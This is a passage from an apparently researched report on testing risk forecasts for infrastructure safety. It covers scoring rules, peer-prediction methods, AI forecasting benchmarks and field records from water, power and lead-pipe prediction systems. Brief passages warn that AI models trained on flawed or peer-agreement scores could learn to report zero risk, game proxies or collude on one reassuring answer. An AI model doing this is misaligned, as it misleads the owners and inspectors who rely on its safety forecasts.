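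An evaluator might ask for the chance of failure if the owner strengthens a beam and the chance if the owner doesn't, and treat the difference as the benefit of strengthening. That difference can be misleading. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates. Governments are more likely to impose a mandate when many people are dying, so a forecaster may expect more deaths with a mandate even if convinced that it saves lives. Similarly, owners are more likely to strengthen beams that worry them, so comparing the two forecasts can understate the benefit of strengthening. The question should therefore ask what would happen if the owner strengthened this beam immediately and nothing else changed. Even then, only one of the two forecasts can be compared with an outcome.

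### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Let q be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is (q − y)². The logarithmic score is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Lower is better for both. Suppose a system gives a 10% chance that the crack will exceed 2 mm. If the crack doesn't exceed 2 mm, the Brier score is 0.01 and the logarithmic score is 0.11. If it does, they are 0.81 and 2.30. Some researchers double the Brier score, as Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) do in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, so published figures aren't always comparable.

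Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters expect the best score if they state what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but states q. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the answer, and the second is zero only when q = p. The expected logarithmic score, −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), is also lowest when q = p.

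The absolute difference between q and y is not a proper score. Its expected value is p + q(1 − 2p), which is lowest at q = 0 whenever p is below one half. A developer who trained a system on this score would teach it to assign zero probability to every unlikely danger.

### Scores for very rare failures

Suppose 1 structure in 10,000 fails each year. A system that always forecasts zero gets a Brier score of 1 for each failure and 0 for every other structure, which averages 0.0001. A system that forecasts the correct base rate p for every structure averages p(1 − p), which is better by only p², or 0.00000001.

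A much more useful system might pick out the 1% of structures that account for half of all failures. It would estimate a 1 in 200 chance of failure for each of those and about 1 in 20,000 for each of the others. The table shows the long-run averages.

| Forecast | Mean Brier score | Mean logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for every structure | 0.00010000 | Infinite |
| 1 in 1,000,000 for every structure | 0.00010000 | 0.00138 |
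| 1 in 10,000 for every structure | 0.00009999 | 0.00102 |
| 1 in 200 for the riskiest 1%, about 1 in 20,000 for the rest | 0.00009975 | 0.00086 |

An owner would pay a lot to know which 1% of structures to inspect first. Compared with forecasting the base rate for every structure, using this knowledge improves the Brier score by about a quarter of 1% and the logarithmic score by 16%. The logarithmic score also distinguishes a forecast of the correct base rate from a forecast of 1 in a million, which the Brier score barely does.

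The drawback of the logarithmic score is that a single failure the system gave a zero chance makes the average penalty infinite, however good the other forecasts were. Language models often round small probabilities to 0%, so the evaluator has to set a minimum probability before the test. A low minimum still allows a very large penalty for a single failure, while a high one hides differences between small probabilities.

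Evaluators still need to observe failures to use either score well. If 1,000 structures are in service for ten years at this failure rate, there is a 37% chance that none fails, in which case the system that always forecast zero gets a perfect score under both rules. A system that forecasts 1 in a million also stays slightly ahead of one that forecasts the correct rate until something fails. On the logarithmic score, one failure cancels the advantage that the lower forecast gains over about 46,500 failure-free structure-years.

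### Forecasting proxy outcomes

Proxy outcomes, such as crack growth, happen often enough to score forecasts against. If 20% of cracks exceed 2 mm within a year, forecasting 0% for every crack gets a Brier score of 0.20, while forecasting 20% for every crack gets a better score of 0.16. A few hundred forecasts are enough to show a difference of that size.

A system may forecast the proxy well and still be poor at predicting failure. Suppose ten of 10,000 beams will fail in the next decade, and 1,000 have fast-growing cracks, including three of the ten. Beams with fast-growing cracks have three times the average risk, but a system that forecasts crack growth perfectly and raises no other concern will miss seven of the ten failures. The evaluator should measure the link between proxy and failure on older records before relying on the proxy. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes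 a similar difficulty with disasters that threaten humanity, for which feedback is slow and proxies are "elusive".

Acting on a proxy can also make it a worse predictor of failure. If an owner repairs every crack that a system forecasts will pass 2 mm, the remaining failures will mostly have other causes, such as rusted bearings. The system may still score very well on cracks even as its forecasts become less relevant to collapse. An owner can also improve the measurement without making the bridge safer, for example by patching the one spot where inspectors measure thickness. Similarly, developers who choose among versions of a system by proxy score may raise the score without improving the safety advice. It helps to use several proxies and keep one secret from both the owner and the developer. Inspectors shouldn't see the forecast before they measure, because an inspector who expects a long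 crack may look harder for one.

Some proxies, such as the condition of steel cables inside concrete, are too expensive to check on every structure. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that a proper scoring rule stays proper even if there is only some chance that anyone will check the answer. An owner could collect forecasts for 1,000 beams and then open up 50 at random. The forecasters don't know which 50, so they have reason to be honest about all 1,000.

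Lehmann also warns about forecasters who lose their reward if the bad event happens. An employee who estimates the firm's chance of bankruptcy, but gets paid only if the firm survives, does best by reporting zero. A similar problem arises if an evaluator's data leave out collapsed bridges because lawyers have the files.

### Correcting for an unreliable check

A cheap check on every structure is another option, but it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a drone photographs 1,000 beams, misses 20% of the cracked ones and flags 5% of the sound ones. An evaluator who treats its results as the truth will mark some good forecasts down. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show how to correct for this:

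1. Estimate the drone's miss rate m and its false alarm rate f, for example by sending inspectors to a random sample of beams.
2. For each forecast, calculate the score S₁ it would get if the beam were cracked and the score S₀ if the beam were sound, using any proper scoring rule.
3. If the drone flags the beam, give the forecast the score [(1 − f)S₁ − mS₀] / (1 − m − f). If it doesn't, give the forecast [(1 − m)S₀ − fS₁] / (1 − m − f).
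4. Average over many beams.

A 10% forecast that a beam is cracked then scores 1.023 if the drone flags the beam and −0.043 if it doesn't. Because the drone flags 80% of cracked beams, the average score for a cracked beam is 0.81, the same Brier score the forecast would get if the beam were known to be cracked. For a sound beam the average is 0.01, which also matches the Brier score.

The correction makes individual scores noisier, especially when m + f is close to 1, because the drone's results are almost unrelated to the truth. It is also sensitive to the estimated error rates. If the drone really flags 6% of sound beams instead of the estimated 5%, the average score of this forecast on a sound beam doubles to 0.021. An error of this size may be tolerable for cracks, but it would hide any difference between forecasts of collapse. The drone's errors must also be unrelated to the forecaster's.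 If an AI system bases its forecasts on the same photographs, both will miss cracks in shadow, and the system will look better than it is.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

When there is no outside check, the evaluator can compare forecasters with one another. Peer prediction does this by measuring how well one person's report predicts another's. Suppose 20% of beams are cracked, and inspectors have the same error rates as the drone. An inspector who sees a crack should expect a second inspector to report one 65% of the time, and an inspector who sees none should expect this about 9% of the time. The evaluator converts the first inspector's report into the matching probability and uses the Brier score to compare it with the second inspector's report. If the second inspector is honest, the first expects the best score by being honest too.

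But the inspectors can get a better (lower) Brier score by colluding. The average is about 0.11 if both are honest and about 0.008 if both always report "no crack", even though those reports are worthless and dangerous.

In an experiment that Lehmann reviews, online workers playing a simple peer prediction game quickly learned to cheat in this way, while workers who got a flat payment were more truthful. Cheating was easy in this game and honesty took no effort, so the result may not apply to difficult forecasts. Even so, a developer who trained several AI models on such a score would risk teaching them all to give the same reassuring answer.

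Reciprocal scoring, the method of Karger and colleagues, works with probabilities and other numerical forecasts:

1. The organisers recruit forecasters with good records and divide them into two groups that have no contact.
2. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other group.
3. The score is the squared distance from that median.
4. The organisers combine the groups' forecasts into an answer to the original question.

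A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question carefully can best predict its answer by doing the same. But if all the forecasters expect each other to be lazy, they could all answer zero and get a perfect score. Karger and colleagues therefore rely on forecasters who care about their reputations, and keep secret who is in each group.

The researchers tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group knew they would be scored on the outcomes. A second, the reciprocal group, would be scored on how close they came to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. A control group had no reward for accuracy. Errors were measured in standard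 deviations from the control group's average, so lower is better. The median was −0.53 for the group scored on outcomes, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. The 17 superforecasters reached −0.87.

Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse on a second measure that also counted the 5%, 25%, 75% and 95% values. Its median score was −0.51, compared with −0.61 for the group scored on outcomes (lower is better). This result may matter more for safety than the first, because the danger usually lies in the extreme values.

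Lehmann objects that the participants were predicting a group known to be better than they were, while in the full method equal groups predict each other. An engineer may try harder to guess a respected panel's view than that of colleagues. In another experiment in Lehmann's review, on unlikely events, scoring people against pooled forecasts improved accuracy about as much as scoring them against outcomes.

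The evidence on long-term forecasts is very thin. In *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020) tested a scheme that rewarded people partly on outcomes and partly by peer prediction. The scheme kept people more engaged, and the researchers took this as a sign that it would also work best for distant events. Lehmann rejects that inference because the average error in every group was worse than random guessing and the study tested no long-term forecasts. Lehmann considers more than 25 methods of this kind and judges the evidence that they make people more truthful to be "limited and generally weak".

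These methods may be more useful for finding good forecasters than for rewarding them. Wang and colleagues used five of them to rank the people in 14 sets of past forecasts, without looking at the outcomes. They then averaged only the forecasts of the top tenth or the top ten people, whichever was more. With each of the five methods, these averages were more accurate overall than four standard ways of pooling everyone's forecasts. However, in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) studied student peer grading and found that most such scores were poor measures of the quality of a person's reports, and that the scores that measured it best were the easiest to manipulate. Adding a statistical model of how graders behave made some methods both better at measuring quality and harder to manipulate.

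### Errors that everyone shares

The main objection to all these methods is that they reward agreement, even when everyone is wrong in the same way. In reciprocal scoring, suppose one group's median is T + b + e₁ and the other's is T + b + e₂, where T is the truth, b is an error both groups share, and e₁ and e₂ are their separate errors. The difference between the medians is e₁ − e₂, so the score is the same however large the shared error is.

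The second study by Karger and colleagues shows how large b can be. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters predicted how many Americans would die from COVID-19 and how many lives each of 13 policies would save. The teams had no contact, yet their policy rankings for 2020 had a rank correlation of 0.83. Their pooled forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual figures were just under 379,000 for 2020 and nearly 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021.

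The low death forecasts don't prove that the policy rankings were wrong, and later studies supported some of the rankings. But both teams could have made the same mistake in their rankings without lowering anyone's score. The pooled forecast ranked a three-week stay-at-home order first among single policies, while several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggest that those studies may have covered less strict orders.

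Liu and Chen estimate error rates without any further inspections, using how often three reports on the same beam agree. Their method has the same weakness. Suppose 200 of 1,000 beams are cracked and three inspectors each have the drone's error rates. Each flags about 200 beams. If their errors are independent, any two both flag about 130, and all three flag about 102. An evaluator can work out the error rates from these counts if they know whether more or less than half the beams are cracked. But if the inspectors all make exactly the same errors, they all flag the same 200 beams. The equations then give error rates of zero, even though each inspector has missed 40 cracked beams and flagged 40 sound ones.

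Rewarding agreement can also suppress a warning that only one person could give. An engineer who has noticed a hole that nobody else has seen can best predict the others' forecasts by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues answer that such private information is rare in large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.5%. But 50 copies of one AI model don't have independent chances, and may all overlook the hole.

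The evaluator can reduce shared error by forming groups that work differently, such as one of structural engineers and one of statisticians with records of past failures. Every round should also include some questions that will soon have answers. Karger and colleagues could tell that the death forecasts were too low only by comparing them with the actual number of deaths.

### Checking that forecasts fit together

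An evaluator can detect contradictions among an AI system's forecasts before any outcome is known. A beam can't be more likely to fail within five years than within ten. The chance that at least one of two beams fails can't be lower than the chance for either beam alone. If a system gives a beam a constant 1% chance of failing each year, its forecast of failure within five years should be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%.

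When a system's forecasts contradict each other, a different set of forecasts would have scored better whatever happened. Suppose a system gives a beam a 3% chance of failing within five years and a 2% chance of failing within ten. The second figure cannot be lower than the first, because the ten years include the first five. Changing both figures to 2.5% lowers, and so improves, the total Brier score whether the beam fails in year three, in year eight or not at all. If the beam survives, the improvement is tiny, from 0.00130 to 0.00125.

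Forecasts for single structures should also add up to a believable total. If a system gives a random sample of American bridges an average failure chance of 1% per year, its forecasts imply more than 6,000 failures a year nationwide, nearly fifty times the actual number. The official Dutch dike models failed a check like this.

Passing a consistency test is only weak evidence that a system's forecasts are accurate. A system that assigns every structure zero probability of failure is consistent, and so is one that assigns every bridge the national average. Because it is easy to ask AI systems thousands of related questions, a developer could also train a system to be consistent without making it any more accurate. The check is best used to rule out systems before more expensive tests.

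### How well AI systems forecast now

The best AI forecasters are now about level with the best humans on general questions that resolve within months. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans won. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, on 99 shared questions. They scored −0.26 that summer, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Neither gap in 2026 was statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, and a team of all 274 bots did much worse, at −12.08.

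ForecastBench, another comparison, gives a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead of the best language models, a gap equal to about a year of the models' progress. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts all dated from 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the institute gives the same caveat and announced a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

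Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, and the forecasters could see the crowd's current estimate. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than this estimate, and none did reliably better after allowing for the number of comparisons. The benchmark's own simple models scored 68.1 with the estimate and 51.5 without it, on an index where always answering 50% earns 50. There is no prediction market for a corroded beam, so an AI adviser would have to assess one without a crowd estimate. Losing the estimate would probably lower the scores of systems with search tools less than it did those of the simple models.

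Neither contest has shown that AI can forecast engineering outcomes. Metaculus does not list structural or fire engineering among its categories, and ForecastBench's other questions come from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. General forecasting skill might carry over to engineering. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters did about as well overall as specialists on 38 questions linked to subjects such as climate change and nuclear war. But those forecasters were human, and the listed subjects did not include structural safety.

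Long-range forecasts, such as a five-year forecast about a beam, are also largely untested. The spring questions on Metaculus all had answers within about five months. The 38 questions date from 2022 and had answers by mid-2025, so they tested forecasts over about three years at most. *How feasible is long-range forecasting* discusses superforecaster data for forecasts up to about a year ahead and concludes that nobody can know how quickly accuracy would decline over much longer periods.

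Bridge owners could test the shorter forecasts themselves. Before each round of inspections, AI systems and experienced inspectors would forecast the same measurements, and the owner would compare both with a simple rule, such as assuming that rust continues at its past rate. If the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores on one question has a standard deviation of 0.15, the owner would need about 480 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a lead of 0.017 points. A large owner could collect that many in a single inspection season.

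## Field records of deployed prediction systems

Some infrastructure fails often enough that predictions about it can be checked against outcomes. Water mains burst every week, manholes catch fire, and a crew that digs up a pipe can see at once whether it is lead. Several American cities have used machine learning to rank such assets by risk, so that crews know where to go first, and researchers have compared the rankings with what happened. These systems are narrow models trained on a city's records, and none of them is a language model or gives advice in words.

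### Burst water mains in Syracuse

Syracuse, New York, has about 200 water main breaks a year and has usually repaired pipes only after they broke. *Using Machine Learning to Assess the Risk of and Prevent Water Main Breaks* (Kumar, Rizvi and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that university researchers and city staff built to change this. The model ranks the city's 5,263 blocks by the chance of a break within three years, using repair records from 2004 onwards, the soil type, and the age, material and diameter of the pipes. The city's digital map had those pipe details for only 2% of the network. An intern copied others from old field notebooks, and the team filled many gaps with rules, such as assuming that every pipe laid before 1920 was cast iron.

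The researchers trained the model on earlier years and tested it on the next three. They counted how many of the 52 blocks the model ranked highest had a break, because the city can replace the mains under about 52 blocks in three years.

| How the 52 blocks were chosen | Blocks with a break within three years (approximate) |
|---|---|
| At random | 4 |
| Oldest pipes | 5 |
| Most past breaks | 25 |
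| Logistic regression, a simple statistical model | 30 |
| Best machine-learning model | 32 |

Precision is the share of listed assets that fail, here 62%, and recall is the share of all failures that the list catches, here 7%. Recall is hard to interpret without the length of the list. About 470 blocks had a break, so even a perfect list of 52 would have caught only 11% of them.

The best model found about eight times as many breaks as random choice, but no city would choose at random. Someone with the repair records and no model could have found 25 of the blocks, so the model's gain over that method was about seven. Past breaks predict new ones well because crews usually weld a piece of iron over the crack, which leaves the rest of the pipe as weak as before. Age alone predicted breaks little better than chance, although many people expect it to matter most. The researchers chose the best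 of several models using the same tests that produced the 62% figure, so that figure is probably slightly too high.

They then ranked the blocks again with data up to the end of 2015. By the end of 2017, there had been 33 breaks on the top 52 blocks. This was a real forecast, but one bad pipe can break several times, so the breaks may have occurred on fewer than 33 blocks. Kumar and colleagues don't say how many breaks occurred on the 52 blocks with the most past breaks, so we can't tell from the trial whether the model kept its lead over the simple rule.

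### Manhole fires in New York

The insulation on old electric cables under New York's streets breaks down over months or years, and each year a few manholes smoke, burn or explode. The power company, Con Edison, worked with Columbia University on a model to rank manholes by risk. Rudin, Waltz and colleagues explain in *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* that much of the data came from notes typed by dispatchers, who had written "service box" in at least 38 different ways. The team first tried to predict events within 60 days, found this too short, and settled on a year.

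In a blind test, researchers ranked the 27,212 manholes in the Bronx by predicted risk using data that excluded 2009, then checked the ranking against that year's events. Eighteen manholes had a serious event in 2009. Eight of them were in the top 10% of the list. Two were in the next 10%, about as many as would be expected by chance.

A random ranking would put eight or more of the 18 events in the top tenth less than once in 5,000 tests, so the model clearly had some skill. But with only 18 events, the long-run share that would fall in the top tenth could be anywhere from about 22% to 69%. The top tenth contained 2,721 manholes, so inspectors would have had to visit about 340 for each one that had a serious event that year. The published result includes no comparison with a simple ranking by past events.

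Feeders, the large cables that supply each neighbourhood, fail much more often, with a few failures every day. By 2008, more than 60% of these failures occurred on the 15% of feeders that the system ranked worst, up from less than 30% in 2005. Fewer than 1% occurred on the quarter it ranked best. The figure for the best-ranked quarter matters more for advice to leave something alone.

Rudin and colleagues also found leakage in the company's records. Some entries had the wrong time, so the consequences of a failure seemed to come before it. Models that learned to detect these entries made perfect predictions that were useless in practice.

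### Building fires in Atlanta

Atlanta's fire department inspected about 2,600 commercial properties a year, mostly the same ones as the year before. *Firebird* (Madaio, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes a model built to show inspectors where fires were most likely. The model was trained on fires up to March 2014 and tested on the following year. It flagged 71% of the properties that had a fire and 20% of those that didn't. About 6% of the properties had a fire over the nearly four years of data, or roughly 1.6% a year. At that rate, about one in 18 flagged properties would have a fire within a year.

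The most useful predictors included floor size, land area and the number of units. Large buildings contain more people and more things that can catch fire, so a list of the city's largest buildings would be a fair baseline for the model. Madaio and colleagues tried several kinds of machine learning but reported no comparison with such a list.

The fire department then assigned its inspectors the 69 properties with the highest scores. Fifteen had gone out of business, and the inspectors found 48 fire code violations. The study gives no figure for a similar group of low-scoring properties, so we can't tell whether 48 is a lot. Inspectors find violations such as blocked exits only in the buildings they visit, whereas fires and burst mains are discovered wherever they happen.

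### Lead pipes in Flint

The same problem affected the search for lead pipes in Flint, Michigan, where a change of water source in 2014 made old pipes corrode and contaminate the drinking water. The city's records were poor, so it didn't know which of its 55,893 properties had lead or galvanised steel in the service line, the pipe that connects a house to the main. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) compared the records with what crews later found. Of 1,489 homes recorded as having copper service lines, about a quarter had lead or galvanised steel.

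In 2016 the first large group of homes was chosen for reasons such as high lead levels in the water or young children in the house. Crews found lead at 165 of the first 171, or 96%. Using the early digs and the city records, the researchers projected that between 20,600 and 37,100 lines needed replacing. By the time the city finished the work in the summer of 2026, crews had dug at nearly 32,000 addresses and replaced or capped about 12,400 lead lines, or 39%, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Flint Replaces All Active Lead Water Lines After Decade-Long Effort* (2026). The projection and the final count may not cover the same homes, since about a third of Flint's homes stood empty in 2016. Even so, the gap between 96% and 39% shows that a hand-picked sample can greatly overstate how common lead lines are.

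The researchers had seen this danger and pressed for a cheaper check. A hydrovac truck loosens the soil with a jet of water and sucks it out, exposing the pipe for as little as $250, while a full excavation that finds only copper costs about $2,500. The city let the researchers choose many of the hydrovac sites, and they chose both representative samples and homes of special interest.

Abernethy and colleagues tested their model on 1,606 held-out homes, where it missed about 3% of the hazardous lines and wrongly flagged about 27% of the safe ones. (The paper swaps these labels in one place, but only this reading fits its overall accuracy of 91.6%.) By September 2017, 81% of replacement visits had found a hazardous line, but officials made most of the decisions about where to replace pipes, so this figure doesn't measure the model's performance. The paper also reports a hit rate of 98%, which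 comes from a simulation of what would have happened if crews had followed its method.

*Auditing Recorded Predictive Lead Service-Line Classifications Against Physical Verification* (Sohail, 2026) cites a later, broader test of a different model of Flint's pipes. Pierre Goovaerts checked his own 2017 model against 26,750 excavations, which covered about half the city's properties. He scored it by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.9 for copper and for galvanised steel but only 0.6 for lead. The lead score rose to 0.8 after Goovaerts changed the method.

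In 2018 the city hired a new contractor, which stopped using the researchers' model. By mid-December crews had checked 10,531 properties and found lead at 1,567, or 15%, according to WaterWorld's *Lead Pipes and Machine Learning*. The drop from 81% to 15% doesn't prove that the model worked, because crews had already replaced many of the lines most likely to be lead, and the mayor had ordered checks of every house on selected blocks, as Water Online (2019) reported. The same article cites an analysis submitted to a court, which found that the new method did worse than choosing homes at random. This is good evidence against the new method, but it doesn't show how well the old model would have done on the remaining homes.

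### Misses that nobody looks for

A prediction system can also have a high hit rate and still miss many cases. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020), a survey, describes 6,228 pipe replacements at 8,833 inspected homes in Flint as "70% accuracy". The figure excludes homes that nobody inspected. A crew that digs only where lead is almost certain can score close to 100% on this measure while leaving thousands of lead pipes in the ground.

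The newest evaluation, from August 2026, shows how large this gap can be. American water utilities may use a predictive model instead of digging to classify a service line, and New York State publishes the method each utility used for each address. Sohail found that New York City had classified 43,215 addresses with a model and recorded all of them as not lead. The city's crews found lead at about 9% of the addresses they physically checked.

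The addresses the model cleared are mostly in newer buildings, which explains part of the difference. After allowing for age, Sohail estimated that between 1,150 and 1,450 of the cleared addresses have lead lines on the public side. The estimate assumes that the addresses the crews checked are otherwise similar to the ones they didn't. If crews tend to go where something looks wrong, the estimate is too high. Sohail could not compare the model's classifications with physical checks directly, because only one address in the city had both.

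The model may not be at fault either. The file contains what the city reported, and the city may have sent uncertain cases to crews or left the model's uncertainty out of the filing. Across the state, 75 of the 153 localities that Sohail examined had recorded the same material for every line they classified with a model. In 68 of these, the utility's physical checks agreed or were too few to tell. In the other seven, the checks had found lead, although in one of the seven the model had classified so few lines that finding no lead among them could easily have been luck.

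Inspecting a random sample of the assets that a system did not flag would help estimate how many problems it missed. Suppose a city has 10,000 service lines and a model flags 1,000. Crews dig up only those 1,000 and find lead in 800, so the city's records don't show how many of the other 9,000 are lead. If 1% are, the model has missed 90 and caught 90% of the lead lines, but if 20% are, it has missed 1,800 and caught only 31%.

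The city then digs up 300 of the unflagged lines, chosen at random, and finds lead in 15, or 5%. That suggests about 450 missed lead lines among the 9,000 unflagged ones, so the model has caught about 64% of the lead lines. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true figure is probably between 52% and 76%. The range is wide, but before the sample the city knew almost nothing about how many lead lines the model had missed.

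Checking 300 random addresses among those New York City has cleared would find about nine lead lines if Sohail's estimate is right. If the checks found none, the rule of three would put the share of lead lines below about 1%. The checks would cost $75,000 at Flint's lowest hydrovac price, though New York's prices may well be higher. The state's guidance already lists a random verification process among the things a utility should propose.

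The sample has to stay random in practice. Hydrovac trucks can't dig through pavement, and in Flint they failed at 20% to 25% of sites. If crews move on to the next house, homes with paved front yards drop out of the sample, and these may have different pipes. The evaluator can check doubtful cases more often than others, as long as they know each asset's chance of selection. A home with a 1 in 10 chance of selection then counts as ten homes in the estimate.

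Selective records can also distort the count of false alarms. *Screening Communal Water Point Functionality and Nominal Capacity in Rural Nigeria* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a rural well or pump works. The researchers trained a version on records up to 2015 and applied it to the 874 later records, all of which were for water points that had failed. With no working water points to compare, they couldn't calculate an AUC or determine how often the model would have classified a working one as failed.

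### Repairs that prevent the predicted failure

Con Edison replaces transformers at any sign of trouble, so nobody can tell whether a replaced transformer would have failed, as Rudin and colleagues point out. An evaluator who counts the replacement as a false alarm lowers the model's score for a warning that may have prevented a failure. A model trained on such records may learn to classify the transformers with the most worrying signs as safe, because Con Edison replaces them before they fail.

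A staggered rollout can solve this problem when the owner can't repair everything at once anyway. Suppose a model picks the 200 riskiest blocks in a city for new water mains. If the city replaces the mains on all 200 and ten of them have a break in the next three years, the rate is 5%. About 9% of all blocks in Syracuse have a break in three years, so the model would seem to have picked unusually safe blocks.

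Suppose instead that the city can afford only 100 replacements now and chooses the blocks by lottery. Over the next three years, mains break on 60 of the 100 blocks still waiting and on five of the 100 with new mains. The breaks on the waiting blocks show that about 60% of the model's warnings were right, and the difference between the groups shows that new mains prevented breaks on about 55 blocks.

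The city should also follow some waiting blocks chosen by the old rule, such as picking those with the most past breaks. If 48 in 100 of those blocks have a break, the model's list is better by 12 in 100. Groups of 100 are too small to establish that difference. The city would need about 270 waiting blocks from each list for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Comparing the years before and after a utility introduces a prediction system gives much weaker evidence of its effect than comparing districts with and without the system in the same summer. Con Edison's networks had no feeder failures on about one summer day in three in 2009, compared with one in five in 2002. The company had done a lot of preventive work in between, but the weather and the demand for electricity had also changed. A utility can compare districts within the same summer if it introduces the system in one district after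 another, in random order.

A comparison group can also show that the recommended action doesn't work. Con Edison used to stress feeders with high-voltage direct current so that weak spots would fail during the test rather than in service. Rudin and colleagues compared the tested feeders with others that the company had judged equally risky but left alone, and the tested ones did no better. The company later adopted modified tests, and feeders that received those did better than the untreated group. The researchers matched the feeders statistically instead of assigning them to groups at random, so the groups may still differ in some hidden way.

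Deciding at random whether to act on a warning is acceptable for leaks that a crew can repair the next morning. It would be wrong for an owner to leave a bridge open on that basis if an AI system had given good reason to close it. Closing the bridge and having engineers examine the part that caused the alarm would at least show whether the defect was real.

### From frequent failures to rare collapses

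No comparable field record appears to exist for a deployed AI ranking of bridges or dams. *BridgeEQA* (2025) reports that American bridges get a new condition rating at least every two years, so an owner could quickly check predicted ratings against new ones. However, a rating is a proxy for failure, and a predicted drop of one point is no larger than the usual disagreement between inspectors.

A model that ranks pipes can use the number of past breaks, which was the best predictor in Syracuse. A bridge usually collapses only once, so a model that ranks bridges has to rely on weaker signs such as rust and age. Success with pipes therefore gives little reason to expect the same precision with bridges.

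Records with many failures can also be a poor test of how well a model predicts serious ones. Syracuse's records use the same label for a cracked pipe and for a break that makes a whole street collapse, so the model's score depends mostly on small breaks. Wide pipes can do far more damage when they break, but they break less often, so a ranking by the chance of any break may put them near the bottom. Con Edison's control-room software separately shows operators which feeder is most likely to fail next and which failure would have the worst consequences.

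The testing methods carry over better than the results. The United States has about 128 bridge failures a year, so evaluators could meaningfully test a national ranking of bridges within a year or two. A single city or state would have too few failures for such a test. If the top tenth of the list caught 44% of a year's failures, as in the Bronx, that would be about 56, compared with about 13 by chance. Evaluators would have to publish the ranking in advance and track which bridges the owners closed or repaired. Even in that top tenth, only about one bridge in 1,100 would fail within the year.

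### From a ranking to open-ended advice

A ranking is easy to score, but even a good one doesn't show which beams are safe, so someone else still has to make the hardest decision, which is how much risk to accept. *On Combining Machine Learning with Decision Making* (2011), which uses Con Edison's data, notes that failures are so rare that it is hard to estimate how likely a given manhole is to fail. Advice that a particular beam may stay in service for five years depends on that kind of estimate. Evaluating it requires the Brier or logarithmic score rather than a count of the failures near the top of a list.

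Open-ended advice can also contain kinds of errors that a ranking can't. A language model may identify the right beam but recommend a useless repair, or answer the question about the beam but miss a cracked weld beside it. None of the field records described here includes a test for such errors.

Owners could still collect similar records for AI advice. Alongside the prose, each answer would need fixed entries for whether to act, by when, because of which defect, and how likely failure is if nobody acts. The system has to fill these in when it gives the advice. Otherwise, a sentence such as "the bearing may need monitoring" can count as a warning if the bearing fails and as reassurance if it doesn't.

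Suppose an AI system has advised owners to leave 5,000 beams as they are. Engineers examine a random sample of 300 and find that six, or 2%, have a serious defect that the system missed. That suggests about 100 such beams among the 5,000, with a plausible range of roughly 40 to 215. The engineers should use ultrasonic or similar tests, because visual inspectors often miss small cracks and would undercount the system's misses. The owners could then estimate how often the system misses defects that a careful examination can find, and could repair the six beams without waiting for any to fail.

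## What regulators accept as evidence

An owner with this kind of evidence may still have to convince a regulator. Regulators have faced the same problem with older tools, which nobody could test against rare disasters either. Two American cases, on fire models and automated track inspection, show what evidence they asked for. Both cases concern tools that do one narrow job.

### Fire models with a measured error

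Engineers use fire models to predict whether a fire in one room of a nuclear plant would destroy cables that the reactor needs for a safe shutdown, because they can't test this with a real fire in the plant. Since 2004, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has let plants follow a fire standard that permits such calculations, in place of its older fixed requirements. The standard allows only models that the NRC accepts and that have been verified and validated, and engineers must stay within each model's limits. Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with experiments.

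The main validation study is NUREG-1824, which the NRC carried out with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organization for the power industry. It covers five models: two collections of simple formulas, two programs that treat each room as a hot layer above a cool one, and the Fire Dynamics Simulator, which most of the Dalmarnock teams used. The first edition, from 2007, compared the models with 26 experiments and gave them qualitative grades, which proved hard to use. The supplement, NRC and EPRI's *Verification and Validation of Selected Fire Models for Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (2016), used 340 experiments and quantified the accuracy of each kind of result, such as smoke temperature or the time until a sprinkler opens.

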